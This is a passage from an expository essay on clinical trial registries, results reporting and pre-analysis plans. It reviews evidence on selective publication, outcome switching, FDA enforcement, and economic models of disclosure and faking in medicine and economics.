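In theory, compulsory registration could be enough without compulsory reporting of results. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models drug companies that decide whether to run trials and which results to publish. If every trial appears in a registry, doctors know which results are missing and assume they are bad, so companies publish the good ones through unraveling. The drawback, as with other disclosure mandates, is that companies run fewer trials.

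To see the trade-off, suppose 100 companies each have one drug with a 50% chance of working, and a single trial would show whether it works. The trial costs $10 million for 50 of the companies, $35 million for 30 and $60 million for 20. A drug earns $100 million if doctors know it works, $25 million if they think it has a 50% chance of working, $3 million if they think the chance is one in six, and nothing if they know it doesn't work.

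With a compulsory registry, doctors can tell an untested drug from a failed one. In this example, a company that skips the trial earns $25 million. A company that runs it earns either $100 million or nothing, for an average of $50 million. The trial therefore adds $25 million to a company's expected earnings, so only the 50 companies whose trials cost less than that run them. Doctors learn the truth about those 50 drugs and nothing about the rest.

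Without a registry, a company can pass off a failed drug as an untested one. Now 80 companies run trials, 40 publish successes and 40 hide failures. Doctors who understand this see 60 drugs with no published trial, of which ten work (half of the 20 that nobody tested), so they put the chance that such a drug works at one in six. A company that skips the trial earns $3 million, while one that runs it earns an average of $51.5 million before paying for the trial. The $48.5 million difference would cover a $35 million trial but not a $60 million one.

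Suppose doctors prescribe any drug with at least an even chance of working. They misjudge a drug if they prescribe it when it is useless or reject it when it works.

| Rule | How doctors interpret silence | Drugs tested | Drugs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registry | They can see whether a trial took place | 50 | 25 |
| No registry | They suspect hidden failures | 80 | 10 |
| No registry | They assume nobody ran a trial | 80 | 50 |

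The first two rows show why Dahm and colleagues think a voluntary results database without a compulsory registry is the better tool in principle. The last row shows why they give registries qualified support when doctors cannot correctly anticipate which companies run trials. Trusting doctors would prescribe all 60 drugs with no published trial, and 50 of those don't work. The last row is probably closer to ordinary medical practice than the second, because many receivers in the experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin were too trusting of silence.

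There is some evidence that companies run fewer trials when they have to reveal failures. Wang (2024) found that sponsors with more to lose from showing rivals what they had learned were less inclined to start new trials under the disclosure rules. But the rules also let companies learn from each other's failures, and the benefit was larger in medical areas where a sponsor had little expertise of its own. The example omits this second effect because each company's drug is unrelated to the others.

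### Comparing journals with the full record

To measure selective publication, researchers need a list of all the trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for the drugs it reviews, because companies that apply for approval must submit their failed trials along with their successful ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles. In 2022, Turner and another group made the same comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

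| | 12 older antidepressants | 4 newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Of these, published | 37 | 15 |
| Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, published accurately | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Of these, unpublished | 22 | 6 |

In journal articles about the older drugs, 94% of the trials appeared positive, while the FDA counted 51% of all the trials as positive. The articles made these drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did. They exaggerated the effect of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 for the older drugs.

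The improvement came after the journal editors' rule and the 2007 law, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of other changes. Journals were also becoming stricter about how authors report trials, and the 2008 study had embarrassed the industry. Even among the newer drugs, a reader of the journals would have missed or misread more than half of the unsuccessful trials.

### Fewer positive results after 2000

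Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

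Registration could explain the drop if earlier researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out two other explanations. Industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result, and the later trials were no more likely to compare the treatment with an active drug rather than a placebo.

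The fall may also have other causes. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Because registration arrived at the same time as these changes, 55 trials are not enough to show how much of the fall registration caused.

### Dropping drugs between phases

A rise in the share of positive results between trial phases can also look like concealment. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,977 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. In industry-sponsored trials, 45.7% of phase 2 results and 70.6% of phase 3 results were significant. In trials sponsored by universities, governments and other non-industry groups, the share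 was about 35% in both phases.

Companies might be hiding failed phase 3 trials, but they might also be testing only their more promising drugs in phase 3. To separate these explanations, the economists read the protocols of the phase 2 trials and looked for a later phase 3 trial of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a company's chance of continuing to phase 3 depended on its phase 2 result, then used that estimate to predict how many phase 3 results would be significant if companies hid nothing.

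| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 | Part that selective continuation explains | Part left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points, not statistically significant |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

Phase 3 results from smaller companies also jumped in frequency at the threshold for significance, which suggests that some sponsors withheld results that fell just short. Adda and colleagues think smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. Their estimate assumes that a phase 3 trial would on average match the statistical strength of the phase 2 trial before it. Larger trials tend to produce stronger statistics, but drugs chosen for good early results tend to do worse the second time, so the assumption could be off in either direction.

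Even so, the registered results appeared less distorted than those in academic journals. Studies of journal articles in several fields have found a spike of results just past the significance threshold, but Adda and colleagues found no such spike on the registry.

A company that drops a weak drug after phase 2 saves money and spares volunteers a pointless trial. This selective continuation does not mislead anyone who can see the phase 2 results. A registry, unlike a journal, lets readers follow a drug through both phases and see how many others stopped along the way.

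### Who pays for the trial

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Tamar Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs, some funded by the maker of one drug and some by the maker of the other or by neither. A drug looked at least a third more effective in trials that its own manufacturer had funded.

The drugs were identical, so differences in quality cannot explain the gap, and differences in trial design and patients explained little of it. Oostrom's evidence suggests that the gap arose because manufacturers were less likely to publish trials in which their own drug did poorly. The gap narrowed as registration requirements took effect.

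### Changing the outcome after registration

A published trial can still mislead through outcome switching, in which researchers replace the outcome they planned to measure with one that turned out better. One example is the Paxil study that GlaxoSmithKline publicized. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) reviewed internal documents about the study in *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*. The protocol listed two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. The researchers had tested at least 19 more outcomes, and the drug did better on four. The 2001 article presented the drug as effective.

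Because registry entries name a trial's outcomes and not only its existence, anyone can check whether the published article changed them. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) did so for 147 adequately registered trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, and found that the primary outcome in the article differed from the registered one in 31%. They could determine the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favored a statistically significant result.

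Registering a trial's outcomes protects readers only if someone checks the published article against them, and the editors who required registration often did not. For the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need correcting. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and 23 of the letters were published. Some journals published all the letters they received, and others published none.

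### How many sponsors report their results

Compliance with the American law was low at first. The UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2012 study finding that about 22% of trials completed in 2009 had reported results as required, and a 2020 investigation finding that sponsors had filed nothing for 31.6% of some 4,700 trials. In an internal analysis released in April 2026, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers. The samples differ, but the figures show little sign of progress since 2020.

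Sponsors often post results late, even for drugs that reach the market. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to post results was longer than the one-year limit.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or stuck in quality control. The messages asked for voluntary compliance before any formal step. The agency had taken few formal steps until then. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fourteen Years Later, FDA Flexes Its ClinicalTrials.gov Enforcement Authority* (2021), it had sent just over 40 pre-notices when it issued its first formal notice in April 2021. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted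 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices by late April 2026.

The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and up to $10,000 more for each day that a violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. Both amounts rise with inflation. The penalty column on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices is blank for all eight recipients, and *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) also found no sign of a fine.

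One case shows how slowly the process moves. In a pre-notice signed on March 17, 2026, *Submission of Clinical Trial Results Information Pursuant to 42 U.S.C. 282(j)*, the FDA told the Canadian company Duchesnay that results were missing for a trial of its nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant teenagers. Duchesnay had entered results in June 2022 but never finished submitting them, and the FDA took almost four years to send a warning. Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that Duchesnay and another company, Addex, received noncompliance letters in October.

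Warnings usually work when the FDA sends them. Califf reported that more than 90% of the first 100 or so pre-notices had resolved the problem, as had all five formal notices sent to companies and researchers by then. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* describes a study of 57 pre-notices in which sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit what was missing. Acceleron, which received the first formal notice, had ignored earlier letters but posted its negative study within a day, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*.

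The weak point is that the FDA sends few warnings. It has sent about 18 pre-notices a year since 2013, and at that rate it would need more than 160 years to cover the 3,000 trials in its March messages. Because the agency seldom uses its legal power, most sponsors can expect to hear nothing for years. According to the FDA's reply (2024), the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for more enforcement and asked the agency to publish its pre-notices so that public attention would add to the pressure. The agency now lists them on its website.

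King & Spalding took the March campaign as a sign that the issue was a priority for Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner. His successors may not share that priority. The agency has had an acting commissioner since the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). It has also let companies fall behind on studies it ordered after approving their products (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*).

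### Why results go missing

Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise sponsors, think only a limited number do this. In their experience, results go unreported because sponsors miss deadlines, staff leave, nobody knows who is responsible, or the original sponsor no longer exists. Lawyers who spoke to Al-Faruque added that some researchers think only about publishing in a journal and don't know that the law also requires a registry entry. Duchesnay's half-finished submission fits these explanations.

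When sponsors sometimes forget to report, a missing result is harder to interpret. Suppose half of 1,000 registered trials succeed, and 300 of the 1,000 have no results. If sponsors publish every success, the 300 are all hidden failures. If 100 of them are successes that sponsors forgot to report, a missing result means a failure only two times in three. A company with a bad result can then pass for a disorganized one, just as a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news in Dye's model. This is a good reason to require results reporting as well as registration, even though registration would be enough in the model by Dahm and colleagues.

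Some sponsors have commercial reasons to withhold trial results. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose results, apparently to keep rivals from learning from them. HEC Paris' *Why pharma firms withhold trial results despite regulation* adds that a company may drop a drug because of what its rivals have disclosed, and then not bother to report its own abandoned trial. Withholding results for competitive reasons harms patients as much as a cover-up does, but the withheld results can be good as well as bad.

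### Europe and the World Health Organization

The European Union has a similar rule with similar problems. Its 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to make the main results available within a year of a trial's end and allows fines for those who don't. The independent French drug bulletin Prescrire reports in *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) that sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of the privately sponsored trials that ended in France in 2021, but only 21% of the publicly sponsored ones.

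Public hospitals and universities have no share price to protect, so the gap suggests that much of the failure to report results has little to do with profits. Commercial sponsors usually have staff to deal with regulators, while an academic researcher may have nobody to file results after the grant ends. Hospitals can choose to fix this. The Greater Paris University Hospitals, for example, plan to publish the results of all the trials they fund by 2028.

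The World Health Organization (WHO) set international standards for trial registration in 2006. According to WHO's *Public disclosure of clinical trial results*, the organization set deadlines for reporting results in 2015 and called on sponsors to publish results from older trials too. In 2017, when about half of all trials went unreported, some of the world's largest funders of medical research agreed to require registration and public results for every trial they support.

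Registries differ widely in what they collect, so in 2025 the WHO published guidance that defines eight minimum items for any summary of results. The WHO cannot fine anyone who ignores the guidance. Funders have more leverage, because a researcher who has left one trial unreported will usually want a grant for another trial.

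## Pre-registration and analysis plans in science

Outside medicine, scientists seldom have a legal duty to register their studies. Journals, funders and professional associations encourage registration, and many researchers do it voluntarily. The commitments they call "pre-registration" differ widely in how much they bind the researcher.

In economics, pre-registration may mean only a short entry in a public list. The American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for randomized trials in 2013. Researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan to an entry, but only about half do, and nobody vets the plans. In psychology, pre-registration normally includes a plan. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researcher collects any data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the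 approved methods.

| Practice | What it is meant to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration alone | Hiding a whole study | Trying many analyses of one study and reporting the best |
| Pre-analysis plan | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Journals can still reject papers with negative results |
| Registered Report | Journals favoring positive results, which gives researchers a reason to search for one | Researchers choose which studies to submit this way |

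### Why an honest analyst needs a plan

People who analyze data for their own use do not need a plan, because they have no reason to mislead themselves. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) studies an analyst who reports to someone with different interests, such as a drug company reporting to a regulator. The analyst can hide results but cannot lie about them.

In their example, an economist tries to run the same trial at two sites. Site 1 produces usable data 90% of the time and site 2 produces it 50% of the time. The economist knows which sites will produce data, but the reader cannot tell a site that produced none from one whose result she hid. She wants a test that wrongly finds an effect no more than 5% of the time. The next table compares four rules she could use. The last column assumes a true effect twice as large as the standard error of each site's estimate.

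| Reader's rule | Chance of finding an effect that isn't there | Chance of finding a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust whatever the economist reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Reject the claim unless he reports both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Look only at site 1 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let him name the sites in advance, and reject the claim if any of them is missing | 4.8% | 72% |

If the economist files a plan before seeing the results, the reader finds a real effect almost as often as she would if she trusted him, and she keeps the error rate below 5%. He has no reason to lie in the plan, because she will reject his claim if he names a site that produces no data, and if he omits a working site, he loses evidence that he expects to help him. After seeing the results, he would gain by claiming that a site with unfavorable results had produced no data.

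Kasy and Spiess show that the best rule for testing a hypothesis, in general, is for the analyst to choose any valid test in advance and for the reader then to assume the worst about every missing result.

### Registration and plans in economics

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the trials, 83 were registered before they ended, and 44 of the 83 had a pre-analysis plan attached.

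One method looks at results close to the 5% significance threshold. An excess of results that only just reach significance suggests either that researchers adjusted their analyses to cross the threshold or that journals rejected near misses, but the counts alone cannot show which. Another method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish a significant result than an insignificant one.

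Registration alone made no detectable difference. Near the significance threshold, results from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it was not.

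Analysis plans made more difference than registration alone. Among registered trials, results near the 5% significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant when researchers had filed a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones in trials with a plan, compared with 2.09 times in registered trials without one. Near the 10% threshold, results were just as likely to be significant with a plan as without one.

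Differences among researchers could explain much of this pattern. The 10-point gap appears only when trials with a plan are compared with registered trials without one. Near the threshold, trials with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered trials. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, while others may file a minimal entry because a journal expects one or because it makes their work look more credible. Registration could then sort researchers into groups without changing their behavior. Brodeur and colleagues raise the possibility of strategic registration and warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, because reluctant researchers would then write them too.

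Other limits come from the study's design. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as registered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 articles met the stricter test of registration before the trial began. They had not planned to compare trials with and without pre-analysis plans, and they call that comparison exploratory. They wrote their own plan after collecting the test statistics, and in it they predicted a sample of over 400 articles and about 20,000 tests.

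Randomized trials also leave little room for improvement, because they show less p-hacking than other methods in economics. In an earlier study, three of the same economists estimated that journals were 4.72 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one when researchers used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. Researchers rarely write analysis plans for such work. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) models the choice between an experiment with a plan and an observational study whose findings the researcher can manipulate, and finds that the experiment is better if the observational study is cheap enough.

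### Departures from the plan

Brodeur and colleagues also compared the outcomes listed in the 83 registry entries with those in the published articles, as Mathieu and colleagues had done for medical trials. About a third of the estimates were for outcomes missing from the entry. Forty articles contained only registered outcomes, 35 mixed registered and unregistered ones, and eight contained no registered outcomes.

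Vague entries make researchers look more faithful to their plans than they are. An entry that lists "health outcomes" covers almost any medical result, while one that lists the number of cardiac arrests covers very few. Among vague entries, 74% of estimates matched a registered outcome, compared with 68% among specific ones. Researchers who want to avoid criticism for deviating from their plans therefore have a reason to give less detail. Ofosu and Posner read 195 plans registered between 2011 and 2016 and concluded that they were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

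Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016) compared published studies with the questionnaires kept by Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a program that runs survey experiments for researchers. About 40% of the published studies left out some of the experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes in the questionnaire. Self-selection into writing plans cannot explain these figures, because the program's records did not depend on researchers volunteering a plan. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, such as questions that belonged to another project.

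To follow Kasy and Spiess's rule and count each missing outcome as a failure, readers would have to find the plan and compare it with the article line by line. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that authors submit their plans with their papers, so that referees or journal staff can make the comparison. Many journals in other fields already require authors to point out departures from the plan, but economics has no such norm.

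### Accepting papers before the results exist

A pre-registered plan does not help a researcher if no journal will publish their negative result. The article *Registered Reports* presents registered reports as a partial solution to a scientific culture that gives researchers few incentives to report negative results or repeat earlier studies.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. They think a plausible reason for the gap is that the Registered Report format reduces publication bias and false positives.

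Authors choose whether to use the Registered Reports format, and those who expect a negative result or want to repeat a study they doubt have the most to gain from guaranteed publication. Registered Reports may therefore contain more false hypotheses than ordinary papers.

That could explain why the figure for Registered Reports is as low as 44%, but not why the other is as high as 96%. Suppose a study detects a real effect 90% of the time and, when there is no effect, wrongly finds one 5% of the time. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, only 90% of their results would be positive. To reach 96% without selection, they would also need to run larger studies. They would get 44% if about 46% of their hypotheses were true.

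### When registration leads to faking

The evidence and models above concern researchers who hide results. Felgenhauer considers a researcher who can also invent results, and finds that registration can make matters worse.

The researcher wants to publish a claim that is as likely to be true as false. He can check it with a test that is right 80% of the time, as in the battery example. He loses 0.15 each time he runs the test and 0.75 if he fakes a positive result, which can include the risk of punishment. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to him, and publishing a false one is worth 0.7, because he would prefer not to mislead people. The editor publishes any positive result.

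Without registration, he can test as often as he likes and show only a positive result. Another test gains him 0.8 × 1 − 0.15 = 0.65 on average if the claim is true, and loses him only 0.01 if it is false (0.2 × 0.7 − 0.15 = −0.01). So after each failure he tests again, until he is almost sure the claim is false. After three failures the claim still has a 1.5% chance of being true, which is barely enough to justify a fourth test. If that fails too, he gives up.

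Felgenhauer measures the quality of publishing as the probability of publishing a true claim minus the probability of publishing a false one. For a researcher who tests up to four times, that is

0.5 × 0.9984 − 0.5 × 0.5904 = 0.204.

Registration limits the researcher to one test. If the test fails, the claim still has a 20% chance of being true, so publishing it is worth an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 to him. That is slightly more than the 0.75 he would lose by faking the result, so he fakes it. The editor now publishes every claim he makes, half of them false, and quality falls to 0.

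Without registration, testing again after one failure, up to three more times, was worth about 0.14 to him, while faking was worth only 0.01. By the time he had run out of useful tests, the claim was so likely to be false that publishing it was worth only about 0.70, too little to make faking worthwhile.

Researchers behave better under registration if they care more about avoiding false claims. If publishing a false claim is worth 0.6 to the researcher, he runs up to three tests without registration, and quality is 0.252. With registration, he runs one honest test and accepts the result, which raises quality to 0.3. Registration has this effect when the payoff from publishing a false claim is below 0.6875.

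| Payoff from publishing a false claim | Behavior without registration | Quality | Behavior with registration | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Up to three tests | 0.252 | One honest test | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | Up to four tests | 0.204 | One test, then faking if it fails | 0 |

For the researcher in the bottom row, registration does harm only if the cost of faking is between about 0.70 and 0.76. Below that range, he would fake with or without registration. Above it, he would never fake, and registration would raise quality from 0.204 to 0.3. A slightly higher chance of exposure could therefore make registration worthwhile. Felgenhauer notes that frequent replication studies should make faking more costly, and recommends also making it costly for researchers to evade registration, for example by running trials before they register.

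The model depends on researchers being more willing to fake evidence for a claim they think might be true. Felgenhauer cites an experiment in which people could earn money by reporting a good outcome they had not seen. They lied more often when good outcomes were more likely.

### Whether plans discourage exploration

A common criticism is that plans discourage researchers from exploring their data or trying new designs. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, agrees that plans greatly reduce data mining if researchers have to report everything they specified. But economists usually want to know both whether a program worked and why, and the right next analysis depends on what the previous one showed. If each of five results can be positive, negative or close to zero, a complete plan has to cover 243 combinations. The time needed to write a detailed plan is a heavier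 burden for junior researchers and those without assistants. Long field trials also run into unplanned events, such as many participants dropping out.

Edward Miguel and colleagues replied in 2014 that with a plan, researchers no longer have to present exploratory work as a formal test. They can still report an unexpected pattern, as long as readers know that they found it by exploring the data. Brodeur and colleagues agree and would let journals publish unplanned analyses if authors label them. Banerjee and colleagues (2020) suggest that researchers publish a short report that gives the planned results as far as possible, and a separate paper that can depart from the plan.

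Coffman and Niederle (2015) doubt that plans add much when other researchers can repeat a study. A replication applies a published analysis to new data, so the original paper serves much of the purpose of a plan. Replication works well for a laboratory experiment that takes an afternoon, but it is less useful for a field trial that took years and cost millions, or when a government has to act before anyone can repeat the study.

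### Whether readers need to know the history

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers should care about how good an analysis is, not whether the researcher planned it. A preregistered plan provides what he calls historical transparency, a record of what the researcher originally meant to do. He thinks contemporary transparency is enough, meaning that researchers explain their choices, publish their data and materials, and show whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable analyses.

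Rubin gives the example of a researcher who tests 20 colors of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. If he claims that jelly beans of any color are linked to acne, hiding the other 19 tests is misleading, because he had 20 chances to be wrong. Rubin sees no problem if he claims only that green jelly beans are linked to acne. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, develops this into a defense of the individual test, arguing that the test of green jelly beans wrongly finds a link 5% of the time, however many other colors the researcher tried.

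The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the opposite view, that the relevant procedure is the whole search. A link found this way is poor evidence, because a researcher who tries 20 colors will probably find something to report even if none of them has any effect.

Rubin's argument is strongest when the hidden tests concern separate questions. Finding no link between red jelly beans and acne provides little evidence about green ones, and a reader who already thought a link with green ones unlikely would not be misled by the omission. In the battery example, all four tests concern the same claim, so hiding three failures removes evidence against it. Rubin accepts that hiding negative results can sometimes bias conclusions about the real world.

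He would deal with hidden tests of the same claim by having researchers share their data, because anyone who opened the jelly-bean files would see all 20 colors. But he notes that a researcher could delete the data on the other 19 before sharing the files. A dated plan that listed 20 colors would expose the deletion, so plans matter most when readers have reason to distrust the researcher.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, shows how much a researcher can change a result by leaving out a single variable. Suppose, using the numbers from one of his examples, that 1,000 people have an illness, half of them mildly and half severely. Nobody with the severe form recovers. Among the mild cases, 50 of 100 untreated patients recover but only 100 of 400 treated ones do, so the treatment halves their recovery rate. A researcher who leaves out severity can truthfully report that 100 of 500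 treated patients recovered, compared with 50 of 500 untreated ones.

A cautious policymaker might compare the worst possible outcome of each choice. From the totals, she can be sure only that at least 10% of all patients would recover if everyone got the treatment, and at least 5% if nobody did. She therefore chooses the treatment, although the full data show that it does harm. Rosenthal proves that in settings like this one, a researcher can lead such a policymaker to any decision by hiding at most one dimension of the data, even if she knows what the researcher wants.

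Rosenthal cites evidence that researchers exploit their choice of variables. Lenz and Sahn (2021) found that over 30% of a sample of observational studies in a leading political science journal reached significance only because of added control variables, and that the articles did not disclose or justify the effect on their results. Analysis plans can rule this out. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) showed that without their plan, they could have reported either positive or negative effects of an aid program on local institutions in Sierra Leone.

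### Whether readers should see everything

More transparency can also leave readers with weaker evidence. Libgober (2022), in *False Positives and Transparency*, models a sender who makes several choices about an experiment, only some of which the receiver may see. The receiver may prefer not to see a choice that biases the result, because the sender then has to reassure her by improving something she can see.

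Suppose half of all claims are true, and an editor publishes a positive result if it makes the claim at least 75% likely to be true. She always sees the study's size. The researcher also chooses between an analysis fixed in advance and a flexible one that makes positive results easier to find.

| Study | True claims that test positive | False claims that test positive | Chance that a positive result is right |
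|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed analysis | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Small, flexible analysis | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Large, fixed analysis | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Large, flexible analysis | 95% | 20% | 83% |

If a plan lets the editor see the analysis, the researcher runs a small study with a fixed analysis, which just meets the editor's standard. Out of 1,000 claims, the editor publishes 450 true ones and 150 false ones. If the editor cannot see the analysis, she assumes it is flexible and rejects small studies. The researcher then runs a large study, if it is not too expensive, and analyzes it flexibly, as the editor expects. The editor publishes 475 true claims and 100 false ones, so she does better without the plan.

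This works only if the editor is suspicious of small studies. If she took them at face value, the researcher would run one, analyze it flexibly, and have no reason to pay for a larger sample. She would then publish 475 true claims and 300 false ones.

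## Why registration depends on investigations being costly and detectable

A registry shows readers how many attempts lie behind a result only if senders list them all. A sender who can make an attempt without registering it will do so whenever it pays. A registry is therefore complete only if, for every attempt he could make,

expected gain from an unregistered attempt < cost of the attempt + chance of detection × penalty.

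The investigator's expected gain is the chance of a good result multiplied by what that result is worth to him. A bad result does him no additional harm, because he can hide it.

Suppose a successful trial is worth $100 million to a drug company, and a trial costs $10 million. If the drug is useless and a trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, a secret trial brings in $5 million on average, so the cost alone deters the company. If the drug has an even chance of success, a secret trial brings in $50 million on average, or $40 million after costs, so the expected penalty must exceed $40 million to deter it. If four out of five secret trials came to light, any penalty above $50 million would be enough. A regulator could impose a larger penalty by refusing to approve the drug.

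An unregistered trial can realistically be detected because so many people are involved in it. An ethics committee must approve it, hospitals host it, patients consent to it, and drug regulators keep files on it. Any of them could notice that it is missing from the registry.

A researcher can run a regression on data he already holds without anyone's permission, and only he will know that he ran it. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) points out that nobody can audit or enforce pre-registration for public datasets, because a researcher can look at the data privately before he registers. Looking first costs almost nothing and will almost never be detected, so almost any gain is enough reason to do it.

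### Registering after the results are in

Even an easily detectable trial can go unregistered if nobody checks. Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, examined 7,218 registered trials published in 2018 and found that researchers had registered only 41.7% of them by the day the first patient enrolled. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 31 earlier studies, found that about half of published trials were registered at all.

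The European Union's registry did much better, with 81 of 87 trials registered on time. The researcher only starts the entry, and a national regulator completes it with details from the ethics committees, so the people who know about the trial help create the record. But only 87 of the 2,086 European trials in the sample used it. One team registered elsewhere after the EU registry declined its entry.

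Late registration can mislead readers more than no registration. Suppose the battery manufacturer runs up to four tests and registers only the one that passes, just before he shows it to the buyer. She sees one entry with a positive result. If she trusts the registry, she raises her belief to 80%, although the correct figure is still 63%.

Al-Durra and colleagues call this selective registration bias, meaning that researchers register a trial only once they intend to publish it. Their main evidence is that 85.2% of the trials registered within a year of submission to a journal were late. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because most trials that take longer than a year would be late if registered so close to submission. The count is more informative, since at least 616 of the 4,205 late registrations were made within a year of submission, when the researchers probably knew their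 results.

*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports that 99 of 439 registered trials were registered at least 30 days late. In 67 of those cases, the researchers could already have seen data on the main outcome. Only one of the 99 articles acknowledged the delay. Many delays are probably innocent. The few researchers in Al-Durra's sample who explained their delays mentioned oversight, ignorance of the rule or a slow registry. But a reader cannot tell whether researchers registered late by mistake or because they wanted to see the data first.

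The penalty for late registration is also small. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 not at all. Nearly all the researchers had to submit elsewhere, but 155 of the trials were eventually published in a journal, typically a year after the first submission. Of these, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same registration rule, and researchers disclosed the late or missing registration in only 24 of the 155 articles.

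When *The BMJ* asked researchers who had registered trials late whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered, and 60 of them incorrectly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, since American law allows a short delay in registration and the journals' rule does not.

A few researchers also change the record. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* compared old and new versions of 11,908 registry entries. In 235 of them (2.0%), someone had later moved the trial's start date so that a late registration looked timely, usually after the trial had ended. Some of these edits may have corrected mistakes, and the rate was well below the predicted 5%. The comparison was possible only because the registry keeps old versions of its entries.

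### When enforcement is imperfect

The same trade-off applies to rules with legal penalties. Sponsors had met the American reporting rules for 77.7% of covered trials by October 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. Dahm and colleagues model how large a fine would have to be to get full compliance.

Suppose a company earns π if it hides a bad result successfully. If the agency catches it, which happens with probability *d*, it earns nothing and pays a fine *F*. It will disclose only if (1 − *d*) × π is no more than *d* × *F*, so the smallest fine that works is

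*F* = π × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

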